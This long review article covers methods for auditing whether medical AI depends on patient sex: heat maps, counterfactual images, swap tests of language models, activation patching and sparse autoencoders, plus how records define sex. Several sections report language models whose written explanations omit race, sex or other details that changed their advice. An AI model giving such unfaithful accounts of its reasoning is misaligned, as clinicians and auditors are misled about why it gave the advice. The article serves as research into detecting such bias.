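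### Comparing maps across models

A single heat map can't separate signs of sex from signs of disease, but comparing maps from several models might. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that compares maps from three models: the disease model under audit, a disease model trained on data balanced by sex, and a model trained to predict sex.

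The auditor makes heat maps for all three models on the same test images, divides each image into regions and ranks the regions by importance. The auditor then takes each region's median rank over all images to get one ranking per model. If the audited model uses sex, its ranking should resemble the sex model's. The rankings could also be similar if it doesn't use sex, since fluid and breast tissue can both appear low in the chest. OSCAR therefore uses linear regression to predict the audited model's ranking and the sex model's ranking from the balanced model's, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of residuals. This partial correlation is near zero if the balanced model's ranking accounts for the similarity, and near 1 if the audited model's ranking differs from the balanced model's in the same regions as the sex model's.

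The researchers planted an extreme bias in models that detect pleural effusion. The 10,000 training X-rays included 4,975 of women with effusion and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without it and 25 of men with it. They planted a similar bias in the opposite direction in a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The probe results below are AUROCs for predicting sex from each disease model's features.

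| Scan and network | Partial correlation | Probe, biased model | Probe, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ResNet50 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Chest X-ray, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Brain MRI, ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

For the first network, the probe barely distinguished the biased model from the balanced one, which is expected if a model can encode sex without using it. The partial correlation was more informative because it fell towards zero on chest X-rays as the researchers made the training data more balanced.

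OSCAR also marks the image regions that contribute most to the correlation. In photographs of faces, where the researchers had linked hair colour to gender, these regions included the lower part of the face. On chest X-rays they were scattered over much of the image. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be partly responsible, but warn that the models' behaviour may not match such human explanations. Reducing the influence of the regions linked to sex helped little on X-rays. ResNet50's accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in the group where it was least accurate, and InceptionV3's fell from 35% to 33%. On face photographs, the same correction raised ResNet50's accuracy in its worst group from 21% to 75%.

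An accuracy of 26% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, so a table of error rates by sex and diagnosis would have revealed this bias without any maps. OSCAR also indicates where the model finds its signal, but to use it an auditor needs suitable training data with recorded sex and must train two more models. The high correlations also come from training sets in which sex predicted the diagnosis 99.5% of the time for X-rays, and hospital data are rarely so lopsided.

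### Images altered until the answer changes

A generated counterfactual image is a realistic version of a patient's scan that a second network has altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. Unlike a heat map, a comparison of the two images can show what changed as well as where. For example, fluid might appear at the bottom of a lung, or the outline of a breast might become stronger. If a scan has to look more female before the classifier reports a disease, an auditor has reason to suspect that the classifier depends on sex.

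However, several features usually change together. The generator learns what a realistic scan looks like from real patients, whose breast tissue, rib cage size and heart size are associated with sex. Disease may be associated with sex too. If most patients with effusion in its training data are women, the generator may add breast tissue whenever it adds fluid.

A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. Two models report effusion when their score exceeds 0.5. Model A's score is 0.9 × fluid, and model B's is 0.6 × fluid + 0.4 × breast tissue, with both features measured from 0 to 1. The generator changes fluid from 0.4 to 0.6 and breast tissue from 0.1 to 0.5.

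| Image | Fluid | Breast tissue | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Generated | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Only fluid changed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The generated image changes both models' answers, and in both cases the patient looks more female, but only model B uses breast tissue. To tell the models apart, the auditor has to change one feature at a time, as in the last row. Such edits require a generator with a separate control for each feature and, like Adler and colleagues' method, can produce unrealistic patients. Even a clean edit of breast tissue tests only that feature, and it doesn't settle whether any set of edits amounts to changing a patient's sex.

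People seem to find counterfactual images easier to understand than heat maps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two attribution methods. The counterfactual images led to better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and none of these measures tests whether someone could use the images to detect a model's dependence on sex.

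### Can clinicians use the maps?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. The online experiment recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The first two cases had no model predictions. Six more had predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

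| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy of 73.0% without a model. With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have prevented a moderate part of the harm or none of it. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

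The planted bias could involve a trait other than sex. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with heat maps that highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obviously wrong, focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected clinicians to notice. If a model used breast tissue as a sign of effusion, its map could highlight the lower chest, where clinicians expect to see fluid, so the mistake would probably be harder to catch.

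*Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares text and visual explanations of a model's advice on chest X-rays, calls an explanation of wrong advice "misleading" if it scores well for correctness and "revealing" if it scores poorly. The Michigan team tried to make its maps revealing, but the maps still gave no clear protection.

No later study appears to have repeated the Michigan experiment. The systematic review describes a related experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the model's advice was helpful on average, the experiment can't show whether the heat maps would have protected the surgeons from a biased model.

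## Do language models disclose when a patient's sex changes their advice?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Clinicians and patients can ask it to explain its advice, and the explanation comes in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. But the explanation is also generated text, and it can omit something that changed the advice. An auditor has to know when the patient's sex changed the advice before checking whether the explanation omits it.

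### How to swap a patient's sex in text

For a swap test, the auditor writes a vignette (a short description of a patient), makes a copy in which only the stated sex differs, and gives both to the model. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so the same vignette can produce different advice from one run to the next. The auditor therefore runs each version many times and compares how often each recommendation appears. If the advice differs by more than chance would explain, the model uses the stated sex directly.

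*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' triage advice with physicians', uses a language model to change the patient's sex in the text. The model is told to swap pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", nouns such as "wife" and "husband", and the "28F" shorthand of Reddit posts, and to leave everything else unchanged. When a vignette mentions more than one person, swapping every gendered word can change people other than the patient. For example, an exam question in *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), another benchmark that uses gender swaps, describes a male newborn delivered to a 26-year-old woman, and a literal swap would change the mother's sex as well as the patient's.

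A careless edit to a question makes the result hard to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to the start of 150 medical exam questions. Across six models, answers with and without a description differed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. But the 20.3% can't be attributed to sex, because each description also stated race, and some gave an age that didn't fit the case. One description was added to a question about a study's statistics, which had no patient.

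### Same symptoms, different urgency

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) describes a much cleaner test. Every patient reports two weeks of constant headache that painkillers don't relieve, blurred vision, nausea on most mornings and sometimes spots before the eyes. Only the last sentence varies, for example "I'm a 25-year-old woman and this has never happened to me before." Wong tested three of the smaller, cheaper models that companies are likely to build into triage apps, running each of seven patients 30 times per model, for 630 runs in total. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room.

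| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At age 25, the difference between the sexes is statistically significant for all three models. Gemini's result is the weakest, with 7 of 30 men and no women (p = 0.011). At 38, only Gemini's difference is significant, and at 65 no model's is. The repeated runs show that the models respond consistently to this one description, but not how often the same difference would appear with other symptoms.

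Wong attributes the difference to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is raised pressure inside the skull with no identifiable cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Wong proposes that the models choose IIH for young women and recommend a doctor's appointment, but give more weight to a tumour or other mass for men and recommend emergency care. This fits the age pattern, as Gemini named IIH for every woman aged 25 or 38 and for no one aged 65.

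The diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. Claude named IIH for every 25-year-old man and woman, yet recommended the emergency room for 29 of 30 men and 2 of 30 women. It also listed a possible mass for 29 of the men, which may explain the difference. But Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of the 25-year-old women and recommended the emergency room for none of them. For 38-year-old women, Claude named IIH in 26 of 30 cases and recommended the emergency room in all 30. Wong didn't test the mechanism directly, for instance by giving the models the same diagnosis for both sexes and asking only how urgent the case was.

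### Bias or base rates?

A doctor who thinks of IIH sooner in a young woman than in a young man is using base rates correctly. Suppose IIH causes these symptoms in 40 of every 100,000 young women and 5 of every 100,000 young men, and a tumour causes them in 5 of every 100,000 people in both groups. (The numbers are invented, but the ratio for IIH is within the published range.) If nothing else caused the symptoms, 11% of the women who had them and 50% of the men would have a tumour.

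The base rates therefore justify a different diagnosis, but they don't determine how soon a doctor should see the patient. An 11% chance of a brain tumour is still high, and IIH itself can permanently damage sight. Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. The models' severity scores support this, averaging between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every group of patients.

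Wong had no clinicians assess the case, so the experiment can't show whether the men's or the women's rate was closer to good practice. The difference in care may also be smaller than the table suggests, because many answers that recommended a doctor's appointment for women also recommended urgent evaluation. Even so, base rates do little to justify Claude's and GPT's advice to young women, because both models sent most 25-year-old men to the emergency room, which implies they treated the symptoms as a possible emergency.

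### Other cases and other models

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, using 50 vignettes from 44 specialties. Clinicians wrote the vignettes so that the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Four older models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek) listed the five most likely diagnoses ten times for each vignette's male and female versions, and the researchers combined the ten lists for each sex into one. At a temperature of 0.5, the male and female lists contained different diagnoses for 58% of vignettes with DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% with Claude and 78% with GPT-4o mini.

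Most of these differences were small. Overlap was the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists, so two lists of five that share four score 0.67. The averages were between 0.66 and 0.78. Some of the difference must be chance, because raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced GPT-4o mini's overlap to 0.50. Tsintsiper and colleagues don't report a comparison between two sets of runs on the same version, which would have shown how much of the difference was chance.

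Tsintsiper and colleagues also removed the patient's sex and asked the models to guess it. All four models always answered "female" for psychiatry and "male" for cardiology. Base rates could still explain this, although the researchers argue that they can't because common psychiatric disorders are only 1.5 to 2 times as frequent in women. A model that always picks the likelier sex would answer "female" every time even if the odds only slightly favoured it. The 50 vignettes were spread over 44 specialties, so most of the results for individual specialties rest on one or two cases. When the models could decline to answer, GPT-4o mini always did, and the others did in 58% to 84% of runs. A model can therefore decline to guess a patient's sex and still give different diagnoses for men and women when the vignette states it.

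*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage by five models, accounts better for chance by setting a 5% threshold in advance for changes due to random variation. All five models exceeded it. Swapping gender changed DeepSeek-V3.1's triage level in 12.0% of cases, and the female version received the less urgent level about twice as often as the male one. Gemini 3 Flash's triage level changed about as often, and the difference was in the same direction but smaller. With another model, the male version received the less urgent level slightly more often, so the direction Wong found is not universal.

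### Teams of models

Some developers now use several copies of a model that answer separately, read each other's answers and agree on a decision. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) ran swap tests on such teams with real cases from a Boston emergency department. Each team makes six decisions about each patient, including how urgent the case is and whether to order a scan.

The test for sex used 118 cases and one model, Qwen3. Neither the separate answers nor the final decisions showed a disparity. But when one copy of the model acted as a hub that passed on the others' views, a gap in scans between the male and female versions appeared during the discussion. Between the separate answers and the first round of debate, the gap changed in ten cases, each time in favour of men.

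If the direction were random, all ten would move in favour of men about once in 1,000 attempts. However, Wang and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory, and with six decisions and four ways of organising a team, such a pattern had many chances to appear. The gap had also disappeared by the time the team decided, so it did not affect the patients' simulated care. The finding does show that comparing only final decisions can miss an earlier dependence on sex.

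The results for race are much stronger. They come from five models and 120 cases. In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, patients described as Black received more urgent triage on average than the same patients described as white. Telling the copy that made the final decision to be fair, or removing race from its input, hardly changed the gap. The other copies' triage levels and test orders already reflected the patient's race.

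### Do the written reasons mention sex?

An auditor could measure disclosure by counting how often the written reasons cite sex as a factor in cases where swapping the patient's sex changed the advice. No published medical study appears to have done this. Wong's prompt asked for reasoning along with the advice, but Wong doesn't report how often the reasoning mentioned sex. The reasoning also comes last in Wong's list of output fields, after the recommended action. If a model fills in the fields in that order, the written reasons can't have influenced its choice of action.

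The closest medical evidence is about race. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with two models and asked every copy to explain its decisions. The final triage level differed between the Black and white versions of the patient in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. In those 62 pairs, the copies wrote 1,983 explanations, and none mentioned race.

Models may cite a patient's sex more readily than race, because medical textbooks often give sex as a reason for suspecting a disease. Even then, the disclosure could be incomplete. For example, a model could tell a young woman that it suggested IIH because the condition is common in women her age, without telling her that it would have sent a man with the same symptoms to the emergency room.

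Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a more general measure. For each piece of information in a question, they estimated how much altering or removing it changed the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations cited it as a reason. The correlation between the two is 1 if the most influential information is also the most cited. On 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question concerned a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than anything else in the question, but Claude's explanations never cited it.

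Demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' medical answers, and the explanations rarely cited them, so there was no sign of a hidden dependence on sex. But Matton and colleagues removed details from the medical questions instead of swapping them. If a model assumes that a patient is male unless told otherwise, its answer won't change when the word "man" is removed, but it might change when "man" is replaced with "woman".

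In their clearest example of hidden dependence on sex, which is not medical, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of runs. When they swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the same, it chose the candidate now described as a woman in 70%. Its explanations cited skills and age, but never gender.

Explanations can also overstate the effect of a patient's sex. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the smallest realistic change to a case of bowel inflammation that would make a different answer correct. It proposed changing the patient from a man to a woman, but its answer stayed the same when they gave it the altered case.

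*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations do help predict how they will behave. In one exception it reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned over $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason, but reversed its prediction when the person's race and marital status changed. For clinical cases, *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024) found that bias in models' multiple-choice answers and bias in their explanations do not always match.

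Another approach is to ask the model directly. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) had models diagnose published cases and state whether the patient's gender was relevant or necessary to the diagnosis. It varied the gender of the persona the model adopted, not the patient's, so it can't show whether the replies were true. Having models diagnose male and female versions of the same case and answer the same question about each would test that.

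### Activation patching

Studying a model's internal numbers avoids relying on its explanations. A probe can find where those numbers encode sex, but not whether the advice depends on them. Activation patching tests dependence by copying numbers from one run into another:

1. Run the model on a short text, such as "The patient is Male", and save the numbers that one layer computes for the word "Male".
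2. Run the model on a clinical text and, at a chosen layer and word, replace its numbers with the saved ones.
3. Let the run continue and check whether the output changes.

According to *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026), this kind of research remains rare in biomedicine. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small model with publicly available weights. When asked to describe a typical patient with multiple sclerosis, the model made the patient female 94% of the time, while about 76% of real US patients are female.

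To find where the model represents gender, they patched one layer and word at a time and calculated a score:

(*p*\* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model writes "Male" before patching, and *p*\* is the probability afterwards. If patching raises it from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.5. The highest scores were mostly in the middle layers, especially layer 18, at the end of the disease's name. Copying the "Male" numbers there at their original strength had little effect, but doubling them made every generated patient male. Information about race was more spread out and harder to change.

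Numbers taken from the words "prostate cancer" also made the patients male. Outside medicine, they changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. The model therefore seems to represent a patient's gender similarly whether it is stated or implied by a disease.

Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether this representation affects clinical advice. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with neutral ones and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered "yes" more often with "Female" patched in than with "Male", by an average of 3.5 percentage points over four wordings of the question. In a separate case of a 63-year-old with a worsening cough, patching gender changed the average rank of the correct diagnosis by 0.24 places.

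These experiments show that altering the internal representation of gender can change the advice. The doubled numbers are larger than those the model normally computes, so the size of the effect could have been misleading. But stating the patient's gender in the prompt produced almost the same difference in depression risk, 3.6 points. An ordinary swap test would therefore have found this dependence, and patching added information about where in the model it arises. Neither method shows whether the difference is wrong, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women.

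### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers must choose what to copy when patching, and a sparse autoencoder can help them decide what to look for. It is a second network that converts the numbers in one layer into a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero for any given word. Ideally, each entry (called a latent) corresponds to a single concept, and researchers can label it by reading the passages that activate it most. They can then raise a latent or set it to zero, convert the list back into the layer's original format and see how the output changes.

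*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied existing autoencoders with about 16,000 latents to two of Google's Gemma 2 models reading hospital notes. Some of the latents' published labels were wrong for medical text. One latent labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart valve replacements. Another responded to "African American", as expected, but also to cocaine use and, in the smaller model, to imprisonment.

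When the researchers raised this latent, the share of patients that the models rated as likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a latent for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. When asked for the patient's race, the models usually named the intended one, but none of their written reasoning cited race. This is stronger evidence of an unfaithful explanation than a swap test alone would give, because the researchers changed the latent directly and left the note unchanged.

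Setting the race latents to zero reduced racial stereotypes when the models invented patients, but it had little effect on realistic tasks, such as looking for signs of a disease in a patient's notes, where it changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in real notes, race is mixed up with clinical concepts the models need. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

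No comparable study of patients' sex appears to exist. Researchers could do one on an open model such as Gemma, but not on the three models in Wong's experiment, because their developers don't give outsiders access to the models' internal numbers.

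## What does the sex or gender field in a medical record mean?

Nearly every method described so far depends on a record of the patient's sex. Probes learn to predict it, swap tests change it, and error-rate comparisons group patients by it. In hospital data this record is often a single letter, M or F, and the letter alone doesn't show which fact about the patient it represents.

### What the field can hold

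Albert and Delano distinguish four things that an entry labelled "sex" may contain:

| Possible content | Where the value comes from | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex assigned at birth | Usually a look at the newborn's external genitalia | No, though someone may overwrite the entry |
| Legal sex | A birth certificate, passport, driving licence or health card | Yes, and one person's documents may disagree |
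| Administrative gender | Registration, for purposes such as billing | Yes, when staff update it |
| Gender identity | The patient's own statement | Yes |

For most patients the four agree, so the record looks the same whichever one the hospital meant to collect. They can differ for transgender people, whose gender identity doesn't match their sex assigned at birth. Before record systems had a separate field for gender identity, many transgender patients may have changed the sex entry so that doctors would treat them with respect. Some may still have to change it to get certain kinds of care. What an F means at a particular hospital can therefore depend on local rules, such as those for changing one's name. If the rules change during the period a dataset covers, the column mixes entries made under different rules. Adding a gender identity field may reduce the pressure to change the sex entry,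 but it doesn't correct or explain the old entries.

A field's label can also change while its value stays the same. *Gender harmony* (McClure, Macumber and colleagues, 2021) traces this through the formats that clinical systems use to exchange data. In early versions of a widely used format from Health Level Seven International (HL7), a standards organisation, the field was called "Sex". Version 2.4 renamed it "Administrative Sex" because the value was not good enough for clinical use. Version 3 renamed it "Administrative Gender" and described its purpose as assigning hospital beds. A US format for insurance transactions has an element called "Gender", defined as a code for the person's sex.

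Medical images use their own format, DICOM, which has one mandatory "Patient Sex" field. When McClure and colleagues wrote, the field had not changed since 1995. Scanners use it in calculations such as estimates of radiation dose. A single letter typed at a reception desk could therefore be labelled "administrative gender" on the ward, "gender" at the insurer and "sex" in the scanner.

### What people read into it

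Clinicians and researchers often infer far more from the letter than any of these definitions supports. According to Albert and Delano, they commonly assume that a patient marked M has a penis, testosterone within a certain range, more muscle and a particular pelvis shape.

Even a correct record of sex assigned at birth doesn't establish a patient's chromosomes, organs or hormone levels. People with Klinefelter syndrome, who typically have two X chromosomes and a Y, are usually assigned male at birth, and people with Turner syndrome, who have only one complete X, are usually assigned female. A woman who has had a hysterectomy is still recorded as F. Hormone levels change with age and treatment. Albert and Delano cite estimates that between 1.7% and 4% of people have sex characteristics that don't fit the usual definition of male or female, though they say the exact number is hard to determine.

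They name three errors that researchers make with the field:

- **Sex confusion** is the failure to work out what "sex" means in a particular dataset. The entry might be any of the four things in the table, and the researchers don't know which.
- **Sex obsession** is the belief that sex, and specifically sex assigned at birth, is the relevant variable for most purposes. Albert and Delano's example is a heart study that built a score for patients' gender by fitting it to their recorded sex, which assumes that nobody in the study was transgender or intersex.
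- **Sex/gender slippage** is the free substitution of one term for the other, as if they were equivalent. A 2017 model of suicide risk, for instance, used "gender" from the records of a medical centre that began collecting gender identity only that year, so the column probably held something else.

Slippage matters in that example because transgender people have a much higher risk of suicide, and a model that treats a sex entry as gender could miss this difference. Sex assigned at birth can be the right variable for some questions, but assuming so without checking is the mistake called sex obsession.

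Albert and Delano saw sex confusion more often than sex obsession. They found no machine-learning paper on health records that explained how its sex data had been gathered or what the data meant. Their article is a critique with selected examples, so it doesn't measure how common these errors are across the field.

### Two definitions in one dataset

MIMIC is a family of free research datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Several of the experiments described earlier used its clinical notes and chest X-rays. The current version covers more than 350,000 patients.

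MIMIC's documentation defines the "gender" column in the main patient table as "the genotypical sex of the patient", meaning the sex indicated by their genes, and *The patients table*, which documents the previous version, gives the same definition. But MIMIC's *The edstays table*, which covers 425,087 emergency visits, defines its "gender" column as the patient's administrative gender recorded in the hospital system.

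Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, points out that the hospital is very unlikely to have given every patient a genetic test. The article in which MIMIC's creators introduced the current version also calls the variable administrative gender, which is far more plausible. But "administrative" describes where the value was stored, not how the hospital obtained it. Barlas says it could have come from a state identity document, a form the patient filled in or a guess by intake staff. It is also unclear how the dataset represents transgender and intersex patients.

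The main table holds one sex or gender value per patient and is meant for information that stays the same for life, while the emergency table holds one value per visit. If a patient's entry changed between visits, the main table can show only one of the values. Researchers could compare the two columns to look for such changes, but even if every value matched, they still wouldn't know where the values came from.

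Other research databases define the field differently. SC CTSI, a research institute in Southern California, describes "Sex" in its data portal as sex assigned at birth and allows "Ambiguous" and "Other" as values. MPOG, a registry of anaesthesia records from many hospitals, provides the patient's "documented sex" at the time of the operation. MPOG says this reflects anatomy more than gender, but each hospital decides which of its own fields to send, so the entries may not match that definition.

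### Counting the field in medical calculators

The same ambiguity affects MDCalc, the website of medical calculators. Two reviews published in 2026 counted how many of its tools use sex or gender: *The extent of gender/sex variables included in clinical algorithms across medical specialties*, by Davis, Danielsen and colleagues, including Albert and Delano, and *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, by Deb, Lim and colleagues.

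| | Davis and colleagues | Deb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tools examined | 602 | 821 |
| Tools with sex or gender | 112 (18.6%) | 84 (10.2%) |
| What counted | Sex or gender changes the score directly, or determines how the tool interprets another input | The tool has an input labelled "sex" or "gender", or uses categories such as male/female |

Davis and colleagues probably found more such tools in a smaller collection because of their rules for what counts. Their count includes calculators that use sex to interpret another input, such as one that gives a point for low haemoglobin and defines "low" differently for men and women. A reviewer looking for a demographic input could leave that calculator out if its screen has no separate box for sex.

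The totals differ too, although both teams set out to cover the whole site. *Bias Risks in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* describes a third review of MDCalc that counted 690 instruments. The site changes over time, and reviewers can disagree about whether a checklist or a unit converter is a clinical tool. Differences in the total affect the percentages. If Davis and colleagues' 112 tools had been among 821, their share would have been 13.6%, much closer to Deb and colleagues' 10.2%.

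Fewer than half of the tools that Davis and colleagues examined came with a written justification for using sex or gender when first developed, and only five had been updated since. Experts have reconsidered the use of sex in CHA2DS2-VASc, a score that estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat and gives women an extra point. Deb and colleagues report that European guidelines dropped sex from the score in 2024, on the grounds that being female mainly modifies the effect of other risk factors.

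Deb and colleagues also checked whether each tool's label matched its answer options, and found mismatches in 16 of the 84 tools. Fifteen asked for "gender" and offered "male" and "female", and one asked for "sex" and offered "man" and "woman". A clinician may enter the same answer whichever label is on the screen, and Deb and colleagues did not examine whether the mismatches change any results. Because the check covers only wording, a tool that asks for "sex" and offers "male" and "female" passes even if its developers took their data from an administrative gender field.

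The origin of the data is therefore more informative than the label. Of the 70 source papers that explicitly reported sex or gender, 55 used health records, 13 used participants' own reports and 2 gave no method. In those 55 papers, the meaning of the input depends on what the record held when the researchers copied it. Deb and colleagues rated 28 of the 84 tools as having a high potential impact on care.

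### Gender Harmony

McClure and colleagues describe an attempt to replace the single field. HL7's Gender Harmony Project began in 2019 and published a model with five separate elements. Two are the name and the pronouns a patient wants staff to use. The other three divide up what the old field ran together:

- **Gender identity** is the patient's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else. Only the patient can supply it, so a newborn has none.
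- **Recorded sex or gender** is a value copied from a particular source, such as a passport or insurance card, along with a note of the source.
- **Sex for clinical use** is a value chosen for a clinical purpose on the basis of observations such as organs, hormone levels or chromosomes. It can be male, female or "specified", which tells the reader to look at the details.

Each element can appear several times in one record, with dates and comments. Take a hypothetical transgender man who takes testosterone and has a cervix. His record might contain the following:

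| Element | Value | Source or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sex or gender | Female | Birth certificate |
| Recorded sex or gender | Male | Driving licence, issued 2021 |
| Gender identity | Man | Patient's statement |
| Sex for clinical use | Male | Choosing a reference range for haemoglobin, given his hormone levels |
| Sex for clinical use | Female | Cervical screening, given his organs |

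If the record held only a single M or F, either the laboratory or the screening programme would be working from the wrong value. The model would also help with kidney estimates. An auditor may not know which sex the laboratory entered into its equation, and a value for clinical use attached to the test would show this. It wouldn't show that the laboratory had chosen well, because someone still has to decide which value suits a patient whose hormones and muscle mass differ from those of the people in the original studies.

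The model is voluntary guidance. McClure and colleagues doubted that the market alone would lead to its wide adoption and thought software companies might need an incentive, such as regulation.

### What changed in the United States

For a few years, US regulation moved in that direction. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems and publishes the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), a list of data that these systems should be able to exchange. The first version had one element for sex or gender, "Birth Sex", although its codes came from HL7's list for administrative gender. Version 2, published in July 2021, added gender identity and sexual orientation.

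Version 3 renamed "Birth Sex" to "Sex" in 2022. ONC officials quoted by EHRIntelligence said that people used the element for more than what was documented at birth. The developers' forum post *Sex USCDI v3 test data incorrect* quotes the new definition as covering "sex and/or gender information". The renamed element was therefore broader and less specific about where the information came from.

ONC also expanded the data that certified record systems had to let users enter. The list in ONC's *§170.315(a)(5) Patient demographics and observations* included gender identity, name to use, pronouns and a "sex parameter for clinical use", which Gender Harmony had earlier called "sex for clinical use". Developers had until January 2026 to comply.

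Before that deadline, on 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which made it US policy to recognise two sexes, male and female. According to ONC's *Enforcement Discretion Notices* (2025), from 21 March 2025 ONC stopped enforcing the requirements for gender identity, sexual orientation, the sex parameter for clinical use, name to use and pronouns. A system could also pass certification if it recorded sex only as female or male.

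In June, ONC's *USCDI Version 3.1* (2025) removed the gender identity and sexual orientation elements and defined sex as "Documentation of a specific instance of sex", with codes for female and male. The definition no longer mentions gender, but it doesn't specify whether sex means sex assigned at birth, legal sex or a clinical observation. A hospital could satisfy it using either a birth certificate or a driving licence.

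In December 2025 the health department proposed to make the changes permanent. Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy* lists all five unenforced elements among those the proposal would delete from the regulation. The department finalised a rule in October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that it kept most of the proposal's core objectives but stopped short of the sweeping overhaul first planned. Software developers should therefore check the final text for each demographic element. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication and some parts on 1 January 2027.

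These standards set requirements for software and don't determine what clinicians must ask. KFF Health News' *Doctors Will No Longer Be Required To Record Patients’ Sexual Orientation* notes that providers may still collect the information, although Medicare dropped the questions from its enrolment forms in February 2025. Some hospitals will probably keep their gender identity fields and others will not, so "sex" could have several meanings in a dataset that pools their records.

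### What should the record contain?

In Britain, the dispute has centred on the Sullivan Review, which the government commissioned in 2024 from Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London. DSIT's *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (2024) set it the task of identifying obstacles to accurate data on both sex and gender identity and proposing good practice. The review appeared in March 2025. According to Murray Blackburn Mackenzie's *Briefing note* (2025), which supports the review, the main finding was that over a decade, data based on gender or gender identity had replaced reliable data on sex in official statistics and research.

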